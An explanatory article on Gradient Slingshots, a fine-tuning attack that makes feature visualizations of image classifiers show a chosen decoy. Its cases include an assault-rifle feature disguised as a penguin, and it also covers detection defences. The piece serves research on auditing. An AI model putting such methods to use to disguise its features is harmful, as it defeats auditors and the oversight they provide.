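# Gradient Slingshots: how a model can be trained to show false feature visualizations

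## What is a feature visualization, and why might one mislead?

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A program synthesizes an image that strongly activates that part, and a person looks at the image and infers what the part detects, such as feathers, wheels, or dog fur. Researchers use the technique mainly on networks that process images, and some have proposed using it to audit them.

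Gradient Slingshots is an attack on feature visualization. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed that whoever supplies a network can alter it so that the synthesized image is a picture chosen in advance, while the network still classifies photographs much as before.

An image network consists of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced, and the last layer gives one score per class ("cat", "gondola" and so on). A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. A layer's activation space has one dimension per neuron, so a layer with 512 neurons has a 512-dimensional activation space. A feature is either a neuron or a direction in this space, and its value for an image is a single number. For a direction, that number is a weighted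 sum of the neurons' activations.

Directions matter because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Much recent work therefore looks for directions that are easier to interpret, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to break a layer's activations down into features.

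### Finding an image or making one

Activation maximization means explaining a feature by the inputs that activate it most. It has a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers study a brain cell by looking for the stimuli that make it fire, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

The simplest way to do this is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the feature most strongly. These images are real and usually varied, but they may not distinguish between things that tend to appear together. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, a feature that responds to grass and one that responds to cows may have much the same top images. Collections are also finite, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*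 that a search may turn up only weak or unstable examples.

The alternative is to synthesize an image, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced for neural networks. This is feature visualization proper. In its plainest form it goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and compute the gradient of the feature's activation. For every pixel, the gradient gives how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly.
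3. Move all the pixels a small distance in the direction that raises the activation. The network's weights stay fixed; only the image changes.
4. Repeat for some set number of steps.

Each step replaces the image x with x + ε∇f(x), where f is the feature and ε is the step size. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of the images in their article. They argue that the method separates what causes an activation from what only occurs alongside it. For example, optimizing an image for a grass feature should not produce a cow, even if cows often appear with grass in photos.

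The plain form doesn't really work. It produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the feature strongly but that a person can't interpret. Olah and colleagues describe these patterns as an optical illusion for networks. They don't fully understand where the patterns come from, but part of the cause seems to be layers that skip over or pool neighbouring pixels, which leave a checkerboard in the gradient. Most of the work on feature visualization since 2009 has gone into removing this noise, and two remedies matter for what follows.

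One method is to optimize frequencies instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall light and dark areas to very fine ones that carry detail. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while the strengths of the waves are much closer to independent, which makes them easier to adjust separately. The program therefore adjusts the waves (the image's Fourier representation), scaled so that each frequency carries equal energy, and it separates the colours in a similar way. This produces cleaner pictures in less time. It doesn't move the peaks of the activation, but it changes how quickly the image moves in each direction, and so which peak it reaches. The same feature with the same weights can therefore yield different pictures under different settings, which is already a small problem for anyone who treats the picture as a fixed property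 of the feature.

The other remedy, transformation robustness, is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step. A speckled pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops working after a small shift, so it is less likely to build up. At every step, Olah and colleagues padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

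Researchers still use this recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on directions that represent human concepts, uses it with rotation, scaling and cropping, and *SALVE* (2025) applies random transformations when visualizing sparse-autoencoder features. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) count the frequency version among the most widely used approaches, but they find that on modern networks it still produces repetitive images that people struggle to interpret.

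### Where the climb ends, and what it passes through

Feature visualization is like climbing through a landscape where each location is a possible image and the height is the activation. The climb starts at an image of noise and only goes uphill, so it stops at the top of whichever hill it started on, which may not be the highest. A quite different image may therefore produce the strongest activation.

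Even a simple detector can almost always tell the images produced during the climb from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They ran the 2017 procedure 35,000 times on the class neurons of Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, and kept 15 snapshots from each run, from early noise to finished picture. They then trained a small six-layer network to distinguish the snapshots from photographs in ImageNet, the field's usual collection of labelled images. The network was right 99.49% of the time on images it had not trained on.

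Ordinary training constrains how a network responds to photographs, but does very little to constrain how it responds to the images between random noise and a finished visualization. In principle, an attacker could therefore alter the visualization by changing the network's responses to those intermediate images, while leaving its responses to photographs alone.

### The audit

A company that sells an image classifier might want to mislead a regulator or customer who is checking what the classifier has learned before anyone relies on it. The auditor may get only black-box access, meaning that they can submit images and see the classifier's answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor who also has the model's weights can inspect every component. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue for this deeper access in *Black-Box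 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, partly because it lets auditors interpret a model more thoroughly.

In this audit, the supplier hands over the model's weights. The auditor picks out features, runs feature visualization on each, and uses the pictures to infer what the model responds to. A picture of something that should play no part in the model's decisions would be a warning. Synthesizing images is attractive here because the auditor may not have the supplier's training data, and without it a search through photographs can miss some of what a feature responds to. The scenario is not entirely invented, since Geirhos and colleagues note that the survey by Nguyen and colleagues recommended building feature visualization into testbeds for AI applications.

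The supplier might hide a bias simply to keep its model accurate. For example, the company might discover that the model relies on gender where it shouldn't, and that removing this bias would reduce its accuracy. In the scenario that Geirhos and colleagues consider, the supplier can change the model in any way but can't control the auditor's procedure, including its settings and the random noise it starts from. They say they don't know whether this scenario will ever become realistic.

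### What was known before

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier can succeed. They added units to trained networks that change little or nothing about how the networks handle photographs but control the response to synthetic images. An auditor could find this alteration by inspecting the network's architecture. The rest of their paper, arguably the more troubling part, does not assume a dishonest supplier.

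They began from a simple thought. If a synthetic cat explains how a network processes real cats, then feeding the synthetic cat back into the network should activate roughly the same units along the way as a real cat does. They tested this on Inception-V1, using neurons in the last layer because there the right answer is known: each neuron stands for one class. They drew ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and took photographs from ImageNet's validation set, leaving out any that the network misclassified. At each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. (Doing every comparison would have taken about eighteen hundred years of computing, so they sampled.)

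The similarity scores are scaled at every layer so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. A good visualization should score near 1 against photographs of its own class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored around 0, meaning that photographs of cats resembled a synthetic cat no more than they resembled photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

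Odd textures in the visualizations could explain the mismatch in early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but the mismatch continues in middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. A reviewer also worried that any unusual image might score badly, so the researchers recomputed the scale with photographs from ImageNet-V2, on which standard models lose 10–15% in accuracy, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Same-class photographs from these collections still resembled one another far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

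That control is weaker than it sounds. It compares NINCO photographs only with each other, never with ImageNet ones, so it shows only that the network treats unfamiliar photographs of one kind consistently. The paper concedes that visualizations may simply be much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO is. For an auditor, either explanation means much the same, that the picture reaches a high activation at the end by a different route from the one photographs take. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one network, one way of making visualizations and ten classes. Passing the test would not prove much either, because a visualization of a grass feature that showed a lifelike cow on grass would pass easily.

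The theoretical part starts from the generous assumption that feature visualization works perfectly, so it always finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the exact values f_max and f_min. The question is how well anyone could then predict the feature's activation on a new image. Always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range.

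Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks, no rule for predicting a feature's values from its visualizations can guarantee an error below (f_max − f_min)/2 on every input, where f_max and f_min are the feature's highest and lowest values. For any such rule and any feature f, there is another feature f′ that reaches the same maximum and minimum values as f on the same images, but for which the rule is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 on some input.

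The core of the proof compares two functions of a single number between 0 and 1, both with their lowest activation at 0 and their highest at 1. The first stays at the minimum until ½ and then climbs in a straight line to the maximum. The second climbs in a straight line from 0, reaches the maximum at ½ and stays there. The visualization is identical for both, but at ½ they differ by the full range, so any prediction there will be off by at least half the range for one of them. Knowing that f comes from a neural network doesn't help, because both functions consist of straight pieces and a large enough network can reproduce any such function exactly.

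Knowing that f only ever increases doesn't help either. Even the cruder question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum has no guaranteed answer. If f is convex (bowl-shaped), the unavoidable error in the theorem drops from half the range to a quarter. The cruder question can be answered if there is a known, low enough limit on how fast f can change. Full guarantees hold only for constant functions and for straight lines in a single variable, which are simple enough to understand without a visualization.

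This is a worst-case result, since the error is measured on the worst input. The theorem proves that a misleading f′ exists but doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they observe that their counterexamples are very simple functions of the sort a network could plausibly learn.

### The question this left open

So misleading networks exist in theory, and anyone can build one by adding extra parts. But an auditor who compares the network with its published design would notice those parts. It was still unclear whether someone could make a standard architecture show a picture of their choosing without adding or removing layers or connections, and without ruining it as a classifier. Bareeva and colleagues found that this is possible through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further so that only its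 weights change.

Bareeva and six colleagues, most of them at institutions in Berlin and Potsdam, including the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, TU Berlin and ATB, posted the first version of "Gradient Slingshots" in January 2024. Its experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs. During 2024 they took the paper to two workshops at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. One was on AI safety, where they called the unaltered architecture the "key distinction" of their approach, and the other was on mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings. They then rewrote the paper substantially, added larger models and an eighth author, Sebastian Lapuschkin, and published it in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, another major machine-learning conference. The latest revision dates from January 2026.

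## How well does it work, and how much does the model change?

The attack succeeds if an auditor who visualizes the feature sees the target image, meaning the picture that the attacker chose in advance, and if the network otherwise behaves as before. Bareeva and colleagues measured both in seven setups, from a six-layer classifier of handwritten digits to CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

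### The measures

Accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. AUROC measures only the altered feature. It is the probability that the feature responds more strongly to a random photograph of its class than to a random photograph of anything else. A perfect feature scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

The researchers score the visualizations using other networks rather than human raters. LPIPS runs two images through an older classifier, AlexNet, and measures how far apart the resulting activations are, so a lower score means a closer resemblance. CLIP converts images and captions into lists of numbers, and a higher cosine similarity between two lists means a better match. The researchers compare each visualization with the target image and with two captions, for example "an image of a dalmatian" and "an image of a wolf spider". Because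 the starting noise varies, they usually make 100 visualizations per network and average the scores.

The scores mean little unless they are compared with the untouched model's scores. Caption scores fall in a narrow range. The visualization of an untouched wolf spider neuron scores 0.29 against the spider caption and 0.23 against the Dalmatian one, so the right caption scores only 0.06 higher than a wrong one. Image scores depend heavily on the target. In the digit classifier, the untouched visualization of a zero already scores 0.88 against a picture of a cross.

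### A spider neuron that shows a Dalmatian

The most detailed results are for ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers chose the output neuron for "wolf spider" and used a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball as the target. They fine-tuned the model for about three hours on one graphics processor, then visualized the neuron with the Fourier method and strong transformation robustness, including random rotations of up to 20 degrees.

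Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the neuron's AUROC stayed at 1.00. The picture's CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.53 to 0.69, and its LPIPS distance fell from 0.69 to 0.59. The score for the Dalmatian caption rose from 0.23 to 0.31, while the score for the spider caption fell from 0.29 to 0.23.

The picture has the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but they aren't arranged as they are in the photograph. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to the type of network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and responds similarly to the same parts in different positions.

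The table shows the main result for each of the five classifiers in which they altered an output neuron.

| Network and images | Feature → target | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | CLIP similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, handwritten digits | zero → cross | 99.67 → 98.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.93 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 (32×32 pixels) | cat → the word "FAKE" | 86.33 → 85.15 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.78 |
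| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet (64×64 pixels) | gondola → combine harvester | 71.89 → 71.40 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.64 → 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (224×224 pixels) | wolf spider → Dalmatian | 76.13 → 75.13 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.53 → 0.69 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet (224×224 pixels) | broccoli → sea lions | 76.97 → 76.06 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.50 |

None of the five networks lost more than about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The two smallest reproduce the cross and the word "FAKE" almost exactly, while ResNet-18 keeps the harvester photograph's general composition, colours and some cloud-like texture.

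The last row, ViT-L/32, is the exception. This model is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters over it. Its visualization's similarity to the caption about sea lions on beige rocks rose from 0.23 to 0.29, while its similarity to broccoli fell from 0.28 to 0.25. But the visualization came no closer to the target image. CLIP similarity went from 0.51 to 0.50, and LPIPS got slightly worse. The researchers describe a rocky scene with figures like sea lions against a blue background. Planting the subject this way may be enough to mislead an auditor, who only wants to know what the neuron responds to, but it is a weaker result than showing an image picked in advance.

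### Balancing the picture against the network's behaviour

The fine-tuning has two aims that pull against each other: to change the visualization, and to keep the network's activations on photographs as they were. A parameter between 0 and 1, called α, sets how much weight the second aim gets. Bareeva and colleagues tested fifteen values of α on the spider neuron, keeping everything else fixed.

When α is between 0.90 and 0.70, the picture barely changes, and its similarity to the target stays at about 0.53. Training penalizes changes in the responses to real photographs too heavily for the network to learn the new picture. At 0.64 the similarity rises to 0.69. It peaks at 0.72 when α is 0.50, but by then accuracy is down to 71.52%. Accuracy keeps falling as α decreases, to 52.09% at 0.30 and 0.21% at 0.05, which is barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. By then the similarity has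 also dropped back to 0.54.

Putting more weight on the picture makes the picture worse. The researchers suggest this is because a very low α changes the activation landscape so much that new peaks appear far from the target, and the climb gets stuck on one of them. They also think the network needs its old features to represent the new image, since a network that can still detect fur and eyes can encode a Dalmatian more easily.

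Results from the digit classifier give some support to this second idea. With an α of 0.005, its accuracy fell to 52.52%, but it produced one of the closest copies of the cross, with an LPIPS distance of 0.03. A network that can store a simple shape directly relies less on its old features, so it can produce the picture even after it has become a poor classifier.

In the same experiments, at an α of 0.30, ResNet-50 mislabelled almost half of all photographs, yet the spider neuron still had an AUROC of 0.99. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 per class, so at 0.99 an average spider photograph ranks below about 500 photographs of other things. With a score that rounds to 1.00, that number could still be as high as about 250. A steady AUROC therefore shows that the neuron still broadly recognizes spiders, but not that it responds to photographs exactly as before.

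No single value of α works well for all networks. The values used for the table range from 0.025 for VGG-9 to 0.9995 for the transformer, and the attacker has to search for them. The researchers list this search among the method's limitations, but it probably protects nobody, because they did it with short training runs on small subsets of the data. Once the settings are known, the transformer attack takes about a minute.

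### Small networks pay more

To test the effect of model size, Bareeva and colleagues trained sixteen versions of VGG, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The versions combined four depths, from 11 to 19 layers, with four widths, the widest having eight times as many filters per layer as the narrowest. In each version, they made the cat neuron's feature visualization show a goldfish.

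The four widest networks lost between 2 and 5 points of accuracy, while the four narrowest lost between 30 and 51. The widest networks also produced pictures closer to the goldfish, with LPIPS distances of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for the narrowest. Adding layers reduced the accuracy loss in most cases but didn't reliably bring the picture closer to the goldfish. The researchers suspect that gradients become too erratic in very deep networks of this kind.

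The claim that the attack barely affects performance holds for networks with spare capacity. The narrow networks might have done better with individual tuning, since all sixteen used an α of 0.01. In a separate experiment on the widest 11-layer design, with a different target, raising α from 0.01 to 0.025 cut the performance loss from 4.4 points to 1.2. Still, the difference between losing 2 points and losing 51 is too large to dismiss, and this helps attackers because companies usually sell far larger networks than these.

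### How a network stores a picture

For the attack to work, the network must in some sense memorize the target, so that it can tell that image apart from everything around it. Bareeva and colleagues propose two ways this could happen.

One possibility is that the network stores the picture directly in its filters. A single filter as large as the input could hold the entire picture, which is how Geirhos and colleagues planted theirs. Standard networks have much smaller filters and discard detail between layers. But a small filter covers a fair part of a 28-pixel digit, and a wide network can divide the picture among many filters. This would explain why small images and wide networks gave the best copies.

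The other is to reuse what the network already represents. Vision models give similar images similar activations in their middle layers, so the feature can learn to respond to a narrow group of images that includes the target. The visualization would then show the right kind of thing but not the exact target image, as happened with the sea lions.

Both explanations fit the pattern of results. They remain hypotheses, because nobody traced the stored picture inside an altered network.

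If reuse matters, some targets should be easier than others. The researchers tested this on the gondola neuron of ResNet-18, changing only the target. A flat pink image, a sketch of a dog and plain grey all worked poorly. Grey had a different problem from the other two. It is the average of the noise from which visualizations start, so the path from start to target shrinks to a small region around the target, and random transformations easily push the image out of that region. Photographs worked better, with no clear difference between those in the training data and those outside it. The closest match came from a bird on water whose outline resembles a gondola.

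This qualifies the paper's claim that the attacker can choose an arbitrary target. A supplier with a small network would do best with an ordinary photograph that shares some shapes with what the feature actually detects. This is a minor constraint, because the supplier would want to show a harmless photograph anyway. However, the test covers only one neuron in one small network.

### Other neurons and another way of looking

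To test whether the wolf spider was a lucky choice, Bareeva and colleagues repeated the attack on the first ten output neurons of ResNet-50, again with the Dalmatian as the target. All ten pictures became more similar to it, with scores that started between 0.49 and 0.57 and ended between 0.65 and 0.72. Every picture also matched the Dalmatian caption better than its own class, and every AUROC stayed at 0.99 or above. Taking neurons in numerical order avoids cherry-picking, but the first ten ImageNet classes are seven fish and three birds, so the sample is not very varied.

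They also checked whether altering the spider neuron had changed the visualizations of those ten neurons. For nine of them, the average CLIP similarity to a reference visualization moved by no more than 0.03. For the hammerhead shark neuron, it fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and varied much more between runs. The researchers conclude that the attack leaves other features unaffected, which slightly overstates the result, given the change in the hammerhead neuron.

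The attack may also work against visualization methods it wasn't designed for. The researchers applied MACO, a popular method for transformers, to the transformer they had already altered, without adapting the attack. MACO also adjusts an image's frequencies but lets the program change fewer things about them. The pictures again matched the sea lion caption better than the broccoli one. They looked like tiles of the false picture, because MACO's recommended settings zoom in on 20–25% of the image at each step. Bareeva and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. It covers one neuron, and MACO is similar to the method they designed the attack against.

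### A rival attack

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) proposed another fine-tuning attack, ProxPulse. Bareeva's team tried it on the spider neuron with the same Dalmatian target. Accuracy fell to 69.03% at one setting and 58.51% at another, while similarity to the target barely changed, ending at 0.53 and 0.54. Gradient Slingshots reached a similarity of 0.69 with 75.13% accuracy.

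This comparison comes from the Gradient Slingshots paper and uses a task that suits that method. ProxPulse was run with its published settings, except for the balance between its two training goals, which was varied. Nanfack and colleagues had mainly used ProxPulse to change every channel in a convolutional layer at once, so that both the synthesized pictures and the top photographs became misleading. In AlexNet this lowered accuracy by less than one point, and most channels in the layer ended up with nearly the same picture. In the published version of that paper, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) again report a loss of under 1%, with tests extending to larger networks such as ResNet-152. The comparison therefore supports only a narrow conclusion, that Gradient Slingshots is better than ProxPulse at giving one output neuron one particular picture.

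Bareeva's team also object that ProxPulse may change what a feature does as well as how it looks, and there is evidence for this. Nanfack and colleagues ranked photographs by how strongly they activated each channel, before and after the attack. In one AlexNet layer the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75, but in another the correlation was −0.28, so the attack had not preserved the original order. The same objection is worth raising about the most realistic test of Gradient Slingshots.

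### The weapon detector

The features so far were all output neurons, which an auditor can interpret without a visualization. The case study's target is a feature inside the network, where a visualization would be useful.

Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector by adding a small network on top of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. They trained the small network on photographs of weapons and ordinary things, but deliberately labelled all the assault rifles "non-weapon". The detector recognized 99.30% of other weapons and classified every assault rifle as a non-weapon.

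They then found the direction in the encoder's activation space that represents assault rifles by averaging the activations for 27 clear photographs of rifles and subtracting the average for 500 random ImageNet photographs. Before the attack, the visualization of this direction shows a rifle. For the attack, they chose a photograph of a gentoo penguin as the target and fine-tuned the encoder for about five minutes. To preserve the encoder's behaviour, they used well under 1% of ImageNet, along with 200 photographs each of rifles and penguins.

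| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.30% | 98.04% |
| AUROC of the feature for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the feature for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CLIP similarity of the visualization to the target | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The visualization now shows a gentoo penguin. It is a different bird from the one in the target photograph, but the pose and background are similar. The similarity score may be slightly too high, because it is computed with a smaller version of CLIP, and an image optimized to activate one CLIP model may score higher with another than it would with a person.

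The researchers imagine an auditor who visualizes the detector's features and works out which answer each one pushes it towards. In the original detector, the auditor would find a rifle feature pushing towards "non-weapon" and discover the bad labels. In the altered detector, the feature pushing towards "non-weapon" looks like a penguin, which seems sensible.

However, nobody carried out this audit. The attackers altered a direction they had computed themselves. An auditor with a sparse autoencoder would find their own directions, and the experiment doesn't show that visualizing those would also produce penguins. An auditor who tested the model on some photographs of assault rifles would also notice the problem at once. The case study is best read as showing that the picture of a hidden feature can be false in a setting where that would matter.

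### Did only the explanation change?

Bareeva and colleagues say their method preserves the network's internal representations and the feature's function. For the weapon detector, the best evidence is that the feature still separates rifles from other images and the detector still makes nearly the same decisions. However, the share of other weapons it misses nearly tripled, from 0.70% to 1.96%.

The penguin score is harder to reconcile with the claim. An AUROC of 0.50 means that the original feature ranked penguins no higher or lower than other images. At 0.62, a random penguin photograph scores higher than a random other image 62% of the time. With only 40 penguin photographs in the test, chance could shift the score by about 0.05, so the rise of 0.12 is probably real. It happened even though the training set for preservation included 200 other penguin photographs, whose activations were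 supposed to stay the same. The feature now responds slightly more strongly to penguins than to other images, which makes the false explanation very slightly true.

The researchers largely did not examine how the rest of the layer changes. Fine-tuning penalizes changes in activations on photographs, and in the ResNet-50 experiment they put 99% of the weight of this penalty on the activations of the whole layer. For the weapon detector, they put all of it on the rifle feature, so the training did not directly preserve the other directions in the layer. They measured the detector's decisions, but a network can reach the same decisions through different activations. They make a similar criticism of ProxPulse, and they acknowledge that the effect on internal representations needs more study.

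The measurements support only the weaker claim that the picture changed far more than the feature's behaviour did. That is enough to mislead an auditor, who would see a clear penguin even though the feature still responds to nearly every assault rifle and has only a slight preference for penguins.

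## Can an auditor detect the manipulation?

In the first version of their paper (January 2024), Bareeva and colleagues tested four possible defences: clipping the gradient, shifting and rotating the image while optimizing it, switching to another optimizer, and looking at the photographs that activate the feature most. Only the last was still a defence in the published version.

### Changing the climb

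The attack depends on gradient ascent, the step-by-step climb from noise to a finished picture, following a predictable path. Fine-tuning changes the feature's responses mainly inside a "tunnel", the region of images between the usual starting noise and the target, so that the gradient there leads towards the target. Anything that moves the ascent off this path might therefore reveal the real feature.

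Gradient clipping prevents very large steps by limiting the length of the gradient. The Adam optimizer sets a separate step size for each number it adjusts, based on recent gradients. Transformation robustness is the random shifting, rotating and rescaling described earlier. The researchers tried each change separately and then all three together on two altered networks, one whose "cat" neuron showed the word "FAKE" and one whose "zero" neuron showed a cross. For each setting, they made 100 visualizations and measured their LPIPS distance to the target and to the untouched network's visualizations. If a defence works, the distance to the target should rise and the distance to the original should fall.

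| Change | Cat: distance to "FAKE" | Cat: distance to original | Zero: distance to cross | Zero: distance to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Transformation robustness | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Adam | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

For the cat neuron, transformation robustness worked well by itself. The picture ended up as far from "FAKE" as the untouched network's picture, and it looked like a cat again. Clipping and Adam did almost nothing. With all three together, the picture moved about halfway away from "FAKE" but hardly any closer to the original cat. This is a problem because, as the researchers point out, people often use all three together.

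The digit results are harder to interpret. Every change removed the cross, but none produced anything that looked like a zero. The distances don't help much, since the untouched network's picture was already at a distance of 0.15 from the cross, slightly closer than the altered network's 0.16. An unreadable picture might make an auditor suspicious, but unmanipulated networks often produce unreadable pictures too.

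Bareeva's team used Adam, clipping and transformation robustness together on both ResNets and both transformers, and the published attack still produced the false subjects. The transformations were substantial. For the transformers, each step included two random rotations of up to 20 degrees, random rescaling, added noise, and a crop to between half and three quarters of the picture.

However, the researchers used clipping alone on the two smallest networks, so it is unclear whether transformation robustness would still make the cat reappear there. They also tried various settings for the auditor and chose which to use. An auditor with different settings might do better, although the false sea lions also appeared with MACO, a method the attack wasn't designed for.

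Changing the step size is also unlikely to expose the manipulation. The first version of the paper includes a proof that the attacker only needs to know a range that contains the step size. If that range is a to b, the attacker can compensate by enlarging the landing zone, the region around the target where the feature's gradient points back towards the target. The zone's radius must be at least (b − a)/(a + b) times the greatest distance from a starting point to the target, which is half that distance if b is three times a. The proof assumes plain gradient ascent and a network that learns the intended gradients exactly.

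Large landing zones take a lot of computation to train. In an early experiment with a small zone on a larger network, Wide ResNet-50, the image was noisy but resembled the target, a Dalmatian, after one step. It then drifted away, which the researchers attribute to the zone being too small. An auditor who saved the intermediate images would have seen a dog appear almost at once, whereas ordinary visualizations usually take shape gradually. In the published attack, the researchers try to keep the gradient near the starting point at its original strength, which probably makes this warning sign less obvious.

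### Starting the climb somewhere else

An auditor could also start the optimization from a different point. In Geirhos and colleagues' scenario, the supplier can't control the auditor's starting noise, but may not need to, because standard visualization software starts from random noise with an average of zero. Bareeva's team therefore centred the attack there.

The auditor could instead start from a photograph, or from noise with a different average or a much wider spread. If fine-tuning changed the feature only inside the tunnel, a climb that started and stayed outside it would behave as it did before the attack.

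This idea seems to be untested, and it might not work as well in a real network. Fine-tuning changes weights that affect the response to every image, so the tunnel has no sharp edges, and a climb that starts outside it could still enter. Starting from a photograph could also leave traces of the photograph in the result, making the result harder to interpret.

An attacker who expected the auditor to try other starting points could train the network on those too. This would mean changing more of the feature's responses, which would take more computation and might reduce the network's accuracy. The auditor could make the attack harder still by choosing starting points at random and keeping them secret.

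### Checking against photographs

The defence in the published paper is to compare the synthetic visualization with the photographs that activate the feature most. If the visualization shows a penguin and the photographs show rifles, the mismatch needs an explanation.

The attacker has to preserve the network's responses to photographs, so many of the photographs that activate a feature most strongly stay the same. An auditor can use them as evidence of what the feature really does, and this evidence is better when the attacker has preserved the feature's behaviour more carefully.

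Bareeva and colleagues compared each feature's top 100 photographs before and after the attack using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no photographs. If two sets of 100 share k photographs, their similarity is J = k/(200 − k), so k = 200J/(1 + J).

The assault rifle feature scored 0.84, meaning about 91 of its top 100 photographs stayed the same. None of the 100 showed a penguin, although the collection included 40 photographs of gentoo penguins. The wolf spider neuron scored 0.56, meaning about 72 photographs stayed the same. In the first version of the paper, the digit neuron scored 0.55 (about 71 photographs) and the cat neuron scored 0.30 (about 46).

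The spider neuron's lower score is less worrying than it looks. The collection has only 50 images of wolf spiders, so at least half of the top 100 images must show something else, even in an unmanipulated network. Changes in that half may not affect what an auditor concludes.

After the attack, the photograph that activated the spider neuron most was of a Dalmatian, even though the photographs used to preserve the network's behaviour included Dalmatians. An auditor who looked only at that photograph would have taken it as confirmation of the false visualization. The auditor therefore has to look at many photographs, and even then the researchers say only that broader sampling "often" recovers the original concept.

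Photographs may be a better guide than feature visualizations even when nobody has manipulated the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well each kind of image helps people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw reference images for one channel (a set of units that apply the same filter across the image) of Inception-V1. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate that channel strongly.

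Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs and, when correct, about 3.7 seconds faster. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people also favoured photographs, and experts did no better than laypeople. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images, which is another reason to look at several.

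The test somewhat favours photographs, because participants had to choose between photographs from the same collection. If a channel responds to grass and the reference photographs show cows on grass, someone who thinks it detects cows will still usually choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues used photographs because people mostly need to understand how networks respond to real images, which is a fair reason. Their results support using photographs to predict ordinary behaviour, but give less evidence about whether people identify the true cause of an activation.

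### Weaknesses of the photograph check

The Jaccard scores measure how many of the top photographs remain in the top set after the attack. They don't measure how often an auditor would notice the attack, though Bareeva's team describe their defence as effective. Calculating the scores also requires the network from before the attack, which an auditor usually doesn't have. The auditor would instead have to judge whether one synthetic picture and a set of photographs show the same thing, and the researchers didn't measure how reliably people can do this.

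They also didn't report how often the check would raise a false alarm on a network that hasn't been manipulated. This could be a serious problem because a mismatch can have innocent causes. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might have a visualization that shows only one of them. One of the main reasons to synthesize an image is to find out whether a neuron responds to cows or to the grass they stand on, yet this check would treat an image of grass alone as a sign of possible fraud.

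Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 features, only one of which has been altered, and 5% of the unaltered ones show a mismatch. The auditor would have about 50 false alarms to sort through. The 5% is an invented figure, but an auditor could estimate the real rate by running the check on networks they had trained themselves.

Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the check also requires labelled test images and may work less well if these differ from the network's training data. If the collection contains no rifles, the auditor sees only other images that activate the feature. In the weapon experiment, the researchers knew what they had hidden and added 40 photographs of assault rifles to the collection, but an outside auditor wouldn't know to add them.

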